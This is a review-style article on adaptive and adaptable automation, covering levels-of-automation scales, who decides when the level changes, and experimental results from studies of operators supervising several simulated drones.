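# Adaptive and Adaptable Automation: Who Sets the Level of Automation When One Person Supervises Several Autonomous Systems

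## Supervising several machines and setting how much each does alone

Automation is adaptive when the system changes, during a task, how much of the work a machine does without its operator, and adaptable when the operator makes that change. Engineers and psychologists have worked on such changes since the 1970s, first for aircraft cockpits and later for industrial plants, cars and groups of unmanned vehicles.

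The clearest example is one operator supervising four drones on a reconnaissance flight. Each drone holds its height and follows its route without help, so for minutes at a time the operator has little to do but watch. Then one drone meets an unexpected threat and needs a new route, another sends back a picture of something that might be a truck, and a third runs low on fuel. The operator could easily handle these requests over ten minutes, but if they arrive within ten seconds, two have to wait while the drones keep flying. Crandall, Della Penna and de Jong (2011), who studied ways of directing an operator's attention among several robots, attribute the difficulty to the limits of human cognition.

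This operator's job is supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring machines that do the detailed work themselves, and intervening when needed. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists five roles that the engineer Thomas Sheridan identified in this job: planning the mission, instructing the machines, monitoring them, intervening to correct them, and learning from the outcome before planning again. A careless plan or vague instruction leads to more monitoring and intervention later. The operator's workload in each role depends on how much each machine does alone.

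### The ten levels of automation

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does without the operator, from fully manual to fully automatic. It is usually measured on a ten-step scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table below paraphrases Sheridan's later, simpler wording of the scale, as it appears in *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003).

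| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
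| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the operator |

At level 4, the drone that needs a new route displays one route, which the operator must then enter. At level 5, it displays the route with an accept button and flies it once the operator presses the button. At level 6, it displays the route with a countdown and turns when the countdown ends, unless the operator stops it. At level 7, it turns first and reports afterwards.

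At level 5, called management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the machine carries out its proposal unless the operator vetoes it in time. An operator who doesn't respond because another drone has their attention has in effect refused the proposal at level 5 but agreed to it at level 6. With four drones, management by consent adds every proposal to the queue of things waiting for the operator. Management by exception keeps the queue short, but a bad proposal goes through whenever the operator is looking at the wrong screen during the veto period.

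Inagaki draws the limit of the operator's final authority at the same place, because from level 6 upward the machine can act without a human decision. He assigns level 6 to a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. The pilot keeps control by pulling up hard enough, but if the pilot does not respond, the computer takes over and flies the escape manoeuvre.

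Level numbers do not carry over from one scale to another. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a different ten-level scale, McDaniel's, on which "consent automation" is level 6. A single machine can also operate at different levels for different parts of its work. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which gathers information, analyses it and selects a response at fairly high levels of automation but leaves control over carrying out the response to a person.

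### From a fixed division of work to a changing one

Static automation stays at one level throughout the task. For a long time designers considered little else, and they asked which jobs to give to people and which to machines. The best-known answer comes from Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that ten psychologists wrote for the American body then planning the future of air traffic control. Later writers call its comparison of people and machines the Fitts list.

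The psychologists judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. They called a person working at full mental capacity "a one-channel computer", a limit that makes it hard for one person to supervise four drones.

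Fitts and colleagues qualified their list because they could not foresee what machines engineers would build, and several entries in the human column are now out of date. Their view of people as monitors has held up better. They wrote that people become bored and inattentive during long quiet spells, and that someone who has stopped following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They suggested that machines should monitor people. In supervisory control, however, people mostly monitor machines, a job for which Fitts and colleagues had thought them unfit.

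Critics found the list too general and lacking in numbers. Inagaki adds a more damaging objection, that the person or machine that does a job better on average may not do it better at every moment. An operator who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may do worse than it six hours later, or under time pressure. Under other fixed rules, designers could automate everything that technology allowed and leave people the rest, or give each job to the machine or the employee, whichever was cheaper. Neither rule takes account of whether the tasks left to people form a job that a person can understand and do. Andes and Rouse (1992), in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, argued that computerising whatever one could helped to explain why most systems for aiding operators had never reached service and some that did went unused.

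Inagaki uses the airliner cockpit to show why a permanent allocation is impractical. An aircraft must be steered sideways and vertically, and automation can do either. If control could never pass between pilot and machine, the designer would have only four options: the pilots do both, the machine does both, the machine does only the sideways steering, or it does only the vertical steering. None of these is practical, because pilots usually do both by hand at takeoff, may give the machine the vertical steering during the climb, often hand over both for the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. The designer therefore has to decide when control changes hands as well as who does what.

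William Rouse, an engineer then at the University of Illinois, reached the same conclusion in a different way. In 1974 he was working on an Air Force project to put artificial intelligence into cockpits. The team first concentrated on getting the technology to work, then ran into situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Fitts-style lists did not help. Rouse later recalled, in a passage that Inagaki quotes, that frustration with the lists led to the question of why a task should be given permanently to one party when, in many situations, either could do it acceptably.

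The idea developed over the next few years. Rouse's *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations* (1975) contrasted static and dynamic allocation of responsibility. A NASA progress report by Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, included a chapter on approaches to adaptive computer aiding. Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, proposed a specific scheme in which the computer serves as a backup decision-maker, accepting responsibility when the person's workload becomes excessive and giving it up when the workload becomes acceptable again. They treated the problem with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and used a threshold to determine when the computer should step in.

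In that scheme the system decides when to open the second till, but the cashier could equally well ring for help. Andes and Rouse list "Who does the adapting?" among six questions that a designer has to answer. The two arrangements are now called adaptive and adaptable automation, a distinction that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo credit to Reinhard Oppermann's work in 1994 and that the psychologist Mark Scerbo also drew in 2001. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level during the task when a rule or measurement triggers the change, for instance when a threat arrives or the operator shows signs of overload. In adaptable automation, the operator changes the level, as a driver does who turns cruise control on for the motorway and off again in town. Inagaki uses "adaptive" for both and treats who decides as a separate choice, so a paper with "adaptive" in its title may have tested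 either kind.

### The overloaded operator and the surprising machine

In 1988, Rouse made the best-known argument for letting the system decide. People have the least attention to spare when they most need an aid, and someone with enough attention to instruct and watch the aid could probably do the task with little or no help. At least some of the time, then, the aid has to start itself. Under adaptable automation, the drone operator with three requests waiting must also notice the overload, choose a drone to hand over, and set its level. The argument is stronger when handing over takes several steps than when it takes one switch. Even with one switch, though, an operator absorbed in a drone's picture may not notice when to press it.

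However, a machine that adjusts its own level of automation can surprise its operator. Charles Billings and David Woods objected in 1994 that adaptive systems could become less predictable, and Inagaki describes how that would happen. The system changes level under one condition, but the operator may expect it to change under a slightly different one. Most of the time, both conditions are met together or not at all. When only one is met, the machine either changes level for no reason the operator can see or fails to change when the operator is counting on it. The operator then has to work out what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next, which uses up the attention that the change was meant to save. A computer can also act on bad data or faulty software, so if it can reassign control, operators may feel obliged to watch it constantly on top of their other work.

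The objection concerns command as well as surprise. Decision authority is the right to make the final choice, including the choice of who controls a task. Billings held that it should stay with the human operator, a principle he called human-centred automation. Inagaki doubts that this principle can hold when a decision has to be made within a second or two. Parasuraman and colleagues found that designers around 1990 mostly sided with the operator. These designers wanted the pilot to consent even to a change in the level of automation, and those of one military system, the Pilot's Associate, allowed action without consent only where delay would have immediate and dire consequences. But the operator has to answer each request for consent, which adds back some of the workload that the automation removed.

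Both sides are concerned with the operator's attention. Rouse considers how much attention it takes to make a change, and his opponents consider how much it takes to notice and understand a change the operator didn't make. Which takes more will differ from one system to another, and Inagaki insists that only experiments, simulations and mathematical models can settle it. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, judged that researchers had made little headway in balancing roles between people and computers more than 60 years after they first recognised the problem.

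### What operators believe and what they do

No matter who sets the level of automation, the result also depends on whether the operator uses the automation and how closely they watch it. Researchers describe this with a few ordinary words, which they use in fairly narrow senses.

Reliability is how often the automation is correct. A smoke alarm that sounds for burnt toast as often as for fire is right half the time it sounds, even if its electronics have never failed. Andes and Rouse similarly define reliability by the aid's expected, repeatable performance rather than the time between breakdowns.

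Trust is the operator's belief that the automation will do its job. A traveller who expects the satellite navigation to find the hotel trusts it. Self-confidence is the operator's belief that they can do the task well by hand, as when a driver is sure of fitting into a tight parking space without the parking assistant. Researchers usually measure both by asking for ratings, but these don't show what the person will actually do. Reliance is the operator's observed use of the automation. A commuter may have high trust in the navigation system but low reliance on it, leaving it off every morning because they know the road. Explaining reliance therefore requires considering self-confidence as well as trust.

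Complacency is checking the automation less often than its reliability warrants. Someone who posts a letter unread because the spell-checker underlined nothing is complacent, since a spell-checker cannot catch "form" typed for "from". Never checking a pocket calculator is probably not complacent, because the calculator is almost never wrong. Better automation can make complacency worse. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that as an imperfect decision aid becomes more reliable, its mistakes become rarer and operators become more likely to follow the mistaken advice without question.

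A mode error is an action based on a mistaken belief about which level of automation is in force. For example, a driver might tap the brake, forget that this switched off the cruise control, and wait for the car to slow down by itself behind a lorry. Pilots use the term more broadly for confusion between any two settings of the same machine, which can be fatal. Inagaki recounts the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in the early 1990s. The pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was following a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute, which is about four times as steep at a normal approach speed. The cockpit displays showed enough to reveal the difference, but the pilots missed it. Operators have more chances to make mode errors when the level of automation changes during a task than when it is fixed. With adaptable automation, operators make the changes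 themselves and so know about them at the time, but with adaptive automation they have to find out from the display.

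## What fixed levels of automation do for an operator of several vehicles

With static automation, an operator never has to check whether the level has changed, but the designer has to choose the level beforehand, without knowing how busy the operator will be. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested three levels in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, and later researchers have compared their results with those of that experiment.

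Ruff and colleagues had twelve participants search for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft, under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. A decision aid gave some participants advice that was always right and others advice that was right 95% of the time, and nobody told them which. The researchers recorded mission efficiency and the percentage of wrong advice that participants caught. They also collected ratings of workload, trust and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next.

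Consent did best overall. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) credits it with clear performance advantages over both other levels. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of aircraft rose. Situation awareness was also highest under consent, though the workload ratings did not always favour that level. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that, with a less reliable aid, trust fell as the number of aircraft grew, but that it was higher when the operator took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

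Consent probably did well because the machine does much of the work that makes four aircraft too many to control by hand, while a person can still reject a bad suggestion. Having to approve every proposal may also explain the workload ratings. The figures for catching wrong advice need some caution because an aid that is right 95% of the time gives a participant only about five bad suggestions in every hundred.

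### Four aircraft at MIT

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan got a very different ranking. Their twelve participants, a mixture of students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Each participant had 30 minutes to hit 19 targets, each within its own short time window. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and the participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat or an aircraft failure. Everyone did one quiet session with seven such events and one busy session with 13, some of which came in groups of two or three within a minute.

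Three participants used each of four versions of the display, which correspond roughly to levels on the Sheridan and Verplank scale.

| Version | Level | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of targets, times and next actions | The operator |
| Passive | 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and a suggestion for relieving each | The operator |
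| Super active | 6 | The timeline, with a veto box up to 30 seconds before each action | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

In the quiet session, the four groups scored about equally well. In the busy session, the super active group scored highest and the active group lowest. The manual and passive groups did not differ reliably from the super active one. Each group had three people, so one unusually good or bad operator could shift a result considerably.

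The super active group's aircraft also spent the least time waiting for attention. Mitchell and colleagues measured waiting because it limits how many vehicles one person can run. Earlier work on ground robots had estimated that number with a simple formula:

number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to correct it. If a drone can run unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to three others in the meantime, for a total of four (90 ÷ 30 + 1). This formula assumes that the operator always turns to the next drone at the right moment. In practice, a drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Mitchell and colleagues added both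 delays to the interaction time. If the delays total 15 seconds per drone, the operator can manage only three (90 ÷ 45 + 1).

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one, while queues accounted for 5% and 11%. Operators whose aircraft waited longer unnoticed tended to have much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89). Mitchell and colleagues concluded that more capable aircraft would not remove the limit on how many one person can supervise. Such aircraft need less help and form shorter queues, but the operator can still fail to notice that one is in trouble.

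Management by exception also had drawbacks. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and the operator then had to make sure that nobody fired on it. Operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busy sessions, and the super active group destroyed more than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, see possible automation bias in the super active group's errors, where people accept a computer's decision without looking for evidence against it. But the manual group, whose computer fired nothing, destroyed the most cancelled targets. Mitchell and colleagues blame the manual group's errors on high workload and a fixed habit of scanning the screens, and the super active group's on complacency. Both explanations are plausible, but eight errors are too few to establish either.

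The super active group also answered routine text messages as slowly as the manual group, which suggests they had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think these operators had to work harder to keep track of the mission when they were no longer doing the arming and firing.

The active version did badly because its highlighted busy periods tempted operators to rearrange the whole schedule. They could request a later time for a target, and a request was almost certain to succeed 15 minutes ahead but had no chance at the last moment. Under pressure, they treated a doubtful prediction about the next 15 minutes as if it were as likely to come true as one about the next five. They kept asking for delays until it was too late, and a change that solved one conflict could create another later in the schedule. While they worked on the timeline, they neglected the map, and some flew their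 aircraft through defended areas.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Cummings and Mitchell compare their active version with the management by consent that Ruff and colleagues had tested, but it was only the closest equivalent among their versions. The active version suggested changes to the schedule, which the operator had to carry out rather than simply approve, and it left all the arming and firing to the operator. The super active version automated the arming and firing. A fairer test of consent would have had the computer request permission before each shot, but no group at MIT used such a display. The active group's poor score is therefore stronger evidence against that scheduling aid than against management by consent.

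Manual control may also have meant different things in the two experiments. Cummings and Mitchell criticise the earlier work for applying a single level of automation to flying, navigation and mission management together. They varied only the level for mission management and kept the other two constant. Even the manual group at MIT therefore had aircraft that flew themselves, which may be why manual control held up with four aircraft there when it had broken down in the 2002 experiment.

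The choice of measures also favoured the super active version. Mitchell and colleagues counted an aircraft as waiting when it circled a target because the operator had forgotten to fire. When the computer fires, most of those delays disappear whether or not the operator has noticed anything. The situation awareness scores have the same weakness, because observers based them partly on delays at targets and on missed targets. The super active group scored best for understanding the current situation, but no better than the others for predicting what would happen next. The source of these scores is also unclear. Mitchell and colleagues say they relied on the observers' ratings after the operators' answers to test questions turned out to be inconsistent with them, whereas Cummings and Mitchell say the same results came from the questions.

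Time pressure is a less complete explanation. It clearly mattered at MIT, where the versions' results differed only in the busy session, but two further Air Force experiments suggest that time pressure alone does not make management by exception the better level. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues described them in the conference proceedings of Vincenzi (2004), *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*. Sixteen participants supervised two or four drones, checking whether software had marked the right objects in the drones' pictures and accepting or rejecting new routes. Under management by exception, the system acted by itself after 40 seconds for a picture and 15 seconds for a route. Participants took about 12 seconds over a picture at either level, so the system rarely acted before they did, and performance was much the same at both levels.

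The follow-up experiment used four drones throughout and cut those limits to 15 and 10 seconds in half the trials. Even then, the system handled only 12.4% of the pictures by itself. Performance still did not differ between consent and exception overall, but under exception the shorter limit made participants work faster and rate their workload higher. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues suggest that participants hurried because a wrong action might go through if they didn't answer in time, so the veto period acted as a deadline when it should have saved them work. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues later cited the 2004 paper alongside the 2002 one as evidence that consent is superior, but the 2004 results don't support that.

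At MIT, operators did let the computer act. They probably had less reason to interfere, since the computer fired only at planned targets and at the planned time, while the less reliable version of the software in the Air Force experiments was wrong about a quarter of the pictures. Both systems were called management by exception, but the MIT system reduced operators' work, while the Air Force system mostly put them under time pressure.

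A veto is also of little use if the operator cannot judge the proposal in the time available. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they had too little training.

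### When neighbouring tasks have different levels

An operator of several drones does many jobs in succession, and the designer can fix a different level of automation for each. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a series of Air Force simulator studies of this approach. One study examined how the display changes from one drone's camera to another's. The picture could switch at once, or it could appear to fly up from the first drone and down to the second, showing the surrounding area on the way. The simulated flight helped participants decide where to point the new camera. It seemed to work best when they could look around from the top and choose when to descend, but the fully automatic version paused there for only two seconds, and Ruff and Calhoun suggest that a longer pause might have worked as well.

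More automation did not always save time. In a study of route planning for one or three drones, participants took longer at the high level of automation than at lower ones, because they spent time checking the work of an imperfect aid. An aid saves time only if checking its route is quicker than working one out, and a route with no explanation can be slow to check. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that the display should make clear why the aid chose a route.

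Operators who approve a computer's proposals without checking them save time but let errors through. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Dunlap and colleagues in which the computer proposed plans for several combat drones and the operator accepted or rejected them. The operators got into the habit of accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at the higher levels of automation they attacked more things that were not targets. Such a habit can form because, after a run of correct proposals, every check has taken several seconds and found no error while another drone waited. The operator checks less carefully, then approves without looking, and accepts a wrong proposal as easily as a right one. This weakens the case for requiring consent, because operators can give it without checking the proposal.

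The next Air Force experiment tested whether the automation level of one task affects performance on another. Whenever new places to photograph came up, participants divided them among the drones and then changed the drones' routes to match. Each task had a low level of automation, where participants made more of the selections by hand, and a high level, where the computer did many of the steps. Participants finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. High automation also helped them with a separate task, analysing pictures, probably because it left them more time to watch for new ones.

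The participants reported fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Participants again performed better on several tasks with similar levels of automation. Porat and colleagues, summarizing this line of work, say that the advantage covered both main tasks and many of the secondary ones.

Ruff and Calhoun take these results as evidence of mode errors. The level stayed the same within each task but changed whenever the operator moved from one task to the next. For example, after the computer has divided up the photographs almost unaided, the operator may open the routing window, expect the same help, and wait for the computer to finish a route that it has left to them. If the levels are reversed, the operator may start doing steps by hand that the computer has already done. Each mistake lasts only a few seconds but can recur,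 because the pair of tasks comes up several times in a mission.

Better performance with similar levels is only indirect evidence of such mistakes, because switching between two ways of working can slow people down even when they know which level is in force. In either case, designers who choose the best level for each task separately may get a worse result than if they used one level for tasks that closely follow one another, because the time saved by automating one task can be lost in the next.

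### Taking over after the automation fails

A high level of automation has another drawback, which appears only when the machine fails and the operator has to take over its job. Researchers call this takeover the return to manual control. They often describe automation by its degree, which depends on both how much the machine does and which stage of the work it does. Highlighting information is a low degree, and choosing and carrying out an action is a high one. An earlier analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled many experiments, found that a higher degree reduced workload and improved routine performance, but worsened situation awareness and the return to manual control. Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

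In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested this with 204 students in a simulation of air traffic control. The students watched a sector that usually contained about eight aircraft and had to prevent any two from coming too close. Half of them had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair at the same height on converging paths and left the student to judge whether they would conflict. The other half had a higher degree, which detected conflicts and resolved them by making one aircraft climb. Both kinds of automation missed the same six of the 30 conflicts that occurred over three half-hour sessions.

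Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the students had to keep aircraft five miles apart. Those with the higher degree still resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the others did, and they raised fewer false alarms. A higher degree usually reduces workload, but their reported workload was only slightly lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

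Each student rated their workload every three minutes on a ten-point scale. When the rating rose one point above the student's own average, the odds that they would resolve the next conflict the automation missed fell by a factor of about 1.75. The same research group had found no effect of workload in an earlier study, so the size of this effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, operators are worst at catching the automation's failures when they are busy and most need its help.

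The participants were students, and drones differ from airliners. Griffiths and colleagues still offer a useful check on the MIT results, because 102 people used each kind of automation, compared with three at MIT. A score that mostly reflects routine work can favour the higher level of automation, whose disadvantage appears only in the few cases that the machine gets wrong.

### One level for quiet and busy periods

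In the busy MIT sessions, some operators could no longer keep up, but the display kept giving them the same amount of help. They could adjust only by changing what they did themselves. One operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, and missed six. He eventually reduced his load by sending two aircraft home, but by then the mission was badly damaged.

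No single level of automation suits both quiet and busy periods, as the formula for the number of vehicles shows. The imaginary operator with four drones could leave each one alone for 90 seconds and then spend 30 seconds on it. If threats start to arrive three times as often, each drone can go only 30 seconds without attention, and the same operator at the same level can manage only two. To manage four, the operator would have to deal with each in ten seconds by leaving much more of the work to the machine. But if the designer fixes that higher level for the whole flight, the operator will have little to do but watch during the quiet hours, and may be slow to take over when the machine makes a mistake.

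## How adaptive automation decides when to change its level

According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, adaptive automation aims to support people only when their performance is in jeopardy. To do this, the system needs a trigger, the rule or measurement that makes it change its level. A computer can detect overload only through things that often accompany it, such as a new threat, a slow answer or a raised heart rate, and any of these can also occur without overload.

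Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, distinguish triggers based on critical events, on measurements of the operator's performance or physiology, and on models of the operator. Designers can also combine them.

### Events, measurements and models

With a critical-event trigger, the designer decides before the mission which events will change the level. For the drone operator, the rule might be to automate more of the route planning whenever a new threat appears on the map. Such a rule needs no sensors on the operator, and mission planners can match it to the tactics they intend to use. An operator who has learned the rule can also predict what the machine will do. But the planners have to foresee the event, and the rule doesn't depend on how the operator is coping, so a new threat changes the level whether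 all four drones are quiet or two requests are already waiting.

Measuring the operator lets the computer treat those two moments differently. It might time the operator's answers, count errors, or record brain activity or pupil size. The level then changes for a person who is struggling and stays the same for one who isn't, and it can change for the same person late in a long shift. The main weakness of performance measures is that the operator has to slow down or make mistakes before help arrives. People can also be slow for reasons other than overload, such as lack of skill or effort. Physiological signals are harder to interpret but might give an earlier warning, since people can strain to keep up before their results suffer.

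A model predicts workload from the tasks in hand, as Chu and Rouse's queueing scheme did in the 1970s. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used a newer model with 24 US Army aviators, who each did four cockpit-like tasks at once. The model supplied a workload score for each of 192 possible combinations of tasks. During a session, the computer tracked the score over the previous ten seconds and projected it five seconds ahead. When the score crossed an upper threshold, the computer picked the task whose automation would relieve the pilot most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the computer picked a task to give back. (In half the sessions, the pilot had to make the change.)

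A model can therefore trigger a change in level before anything has gone wrong. In this experiment, though, the computer could look ahead because it had the script of the session, which it would not have in a real mission. A model of this kind also gives every operator the same score for the same tasks, however skilled or tired they are.

### An algorithm that scores the operator's speed

The Air Force researchers who had studied neighbouring tasks with different levels of automation chose to measure performance. Miller's master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger* (2013), explains their algorithm in detail and proposes a change to it.

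Miller's participants supervised three simulated drones for 15 minutes at a time. They clicked on red aircraft that appeared on the map and on warning lights that turned yellow, assigned new targets to the drones, approved new routes, and counted the green diamonds in the drones' pictures. Only the picture task changed its level of automation, and its three levels don't correspond to the numbers on Sheridan's scale. At level 1, the computer offered eight possible counts. At level 2, it highlighted the one it recommended. At level 3, it showed only its recommendation, which the operator could accept or reject. If the operator didn't answer within 20 seconds, the computer accepted the recommendation itself. The recommendation was right 80% of the time.

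The algorithm runs each time the operator finishes a task. It compares the time taken with a three-second window centred on the average time from earlier studies. A slower time scores +1, a faster time scores −1, and a time within the window scores 0. The algorithm multiplies this score by the task's weight and adds the result to a running tally. The picture task moves up a level when the tally reaches an upper limit and down a level when it reaches zero. After each change, the tally restarts from a value between the limits. If the picture task is already at the top or bottom level, the tally stays at the limit.

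In the earlier versions, every task had a weight of 1. Miller calculated weights from each task's priority and from how often it came up:

weight = 2 × priority ÷ occurrences per session, rounded down

Spotting red aircraft had a priority of 45 and came up 17 times, so its weight was 5 (2 × 45 ÷ 17 = 5.3). Dividing by the number of occurrences keeps a frequent minor task from outweighing a rare important one. It is also why the two planning tasks, assigning targets and approving routes, have slightly higher weights than spotting red aircraft despite their lower priority.

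| Task | Expected time (seconds) | Average time in Miller's experiment (seconds) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red aircraft | 6–9 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Assigning targets | 6–9 | 10.9 | 6 |
| Approving routes | 33–36 | 25.3 | 6 |
| Picture | 10–13 | 12.0 | 1 |
| Warning light | 8–11 | 11.9 | 1 |

With these weights, the tally runs from 0 to 8 and restarts at 4. With equal weights, it runs from 0 to 5 and restarts at 2, so three slow tasks raise the level and two fast ones lower it. Miller compares the two versions on an imaginary sequence of 14 tasks.

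| Task | Time | Weighted tally | Weighted level | Equal-weight tally | Equal-weight level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1. Red aircraft | Fast | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Warning light | Fast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Picture | Expected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Warning light | Slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Warning light | Slow | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Warning light | Slow | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
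| 7. Red aircraft | Slow | 4 (restart) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 8. Planning | Slow | 4 (restart) | 3 | 2 (restart) | 2 |
| 9. Planning | Slow | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10. Picture | Fast | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 11. Warning light | Fast | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 12. Picture | Fast | 5 | 3 | 2 (restart) | 1 |
| 13. Picture | Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 14. Red aircraft | Fast | 4 (restart) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The levels first differ at task 7, when the operator is slow to click on a red aircraft. With unequal weights, this adds 5 to a tally of 3, which reaches the limit of 8 and moves the picture task to level 2. Task 8, a slow planning task, adds 6 to the restarted tally and moves the picture task to level 3. With equal weights, tasks 7 and 8 add 1 each, which is just enough to reach level 2.

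The operator then speeds up on three pictures and a warning light. With equal weights, the first three of these fast answers bring the picture task back to level 1. With unequal weights, all four only reduce the tally from 8 to 4, so after the same 14 responses the level is still 2. It does not fall until the operator responds quickly to another red aircraft.

### Does it matter when the level changes?

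Calhoun, Ward and Ruff compared an early version of the algorithm with static automation in 2011. According to Ruff and Calhoun, participants did better on the picture task and on other tasks when the level changed with their performance. They also preferred the changing level and felt that it reduced their workload. However, the level went up more often than it came down, which tended to keep participants at high levels, where complacency is more likely. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to people performing better with more automation and so finding it harder to qualify for less, which is puzzling because good performance lowers the level.

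In 2012, Calhoun, Ruff, Spriggs and Murray made the algorithm asymmetric, so that operators could move to a lower level of automation more easily than to a higher one. Participants were faster and more accurate with the pictures than under static automation, and the algorithm now kept them at lower levels. In both experiments, the number and timing of the changes varied considerably between participants and between trials.

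These results do not show that the changes came at the right moments. A level that changes every few minutes might help by keeping people alert, whatever the reason for each change. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this with 24 participants. The asymmetric algorithm changed the level according to performance for one group, while a clock changed it for the other at a rate taken from an earlier experiment. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

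This doesn't prove that a clock works as well as a measurement. A result that is not statistically significant may still be compatible with a large difference. If the groups had 12 people each, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. In Miller's experiment, which used the same simulation, picture accuracy had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment with 24 people would miss a true advantage of ten points about half the time. To show that the two triggers were equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what difference was too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

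The level also changed significantly more often in the performance group, so the groups differed in more than the reason for the changes. The extra changes could have helped that group if changes keep people alert, or hurt it if they distract people. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with a yoked design to remove this difference. The researchers would pair each participant in one group with a participant in the other and give both the same changes at the same times. Only one partner's performance would determine the changes, so any difference in results would have to come from whether the changes matched the participant's own performance.

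Yoking also has a limitation when both partners fly the same scripted mission, because they will be busy at the same moments and a change that suits one will often suit the other. Equal performance might then mean only that fitting the changes to the individual adds little benefit beyond fitting them to mission events.

Miller's own experiment compared the weighted and equal-weight versions in two groups totaling 32 participants. The groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy on the pictures or the red aircraft. The level changed about eight times per session in the weighted version and about four times in the equal-weight version, but participants using the weighted version reported less surprise at what the automation did. Billings and Woods had objected that adaptive systems would be unpredictable, and this result suggests that people may accept frequent changes that make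 sense to them. The evidence is weak because surprise was the only one of 12 ratings with a significant difference, which could easily happen by chance.

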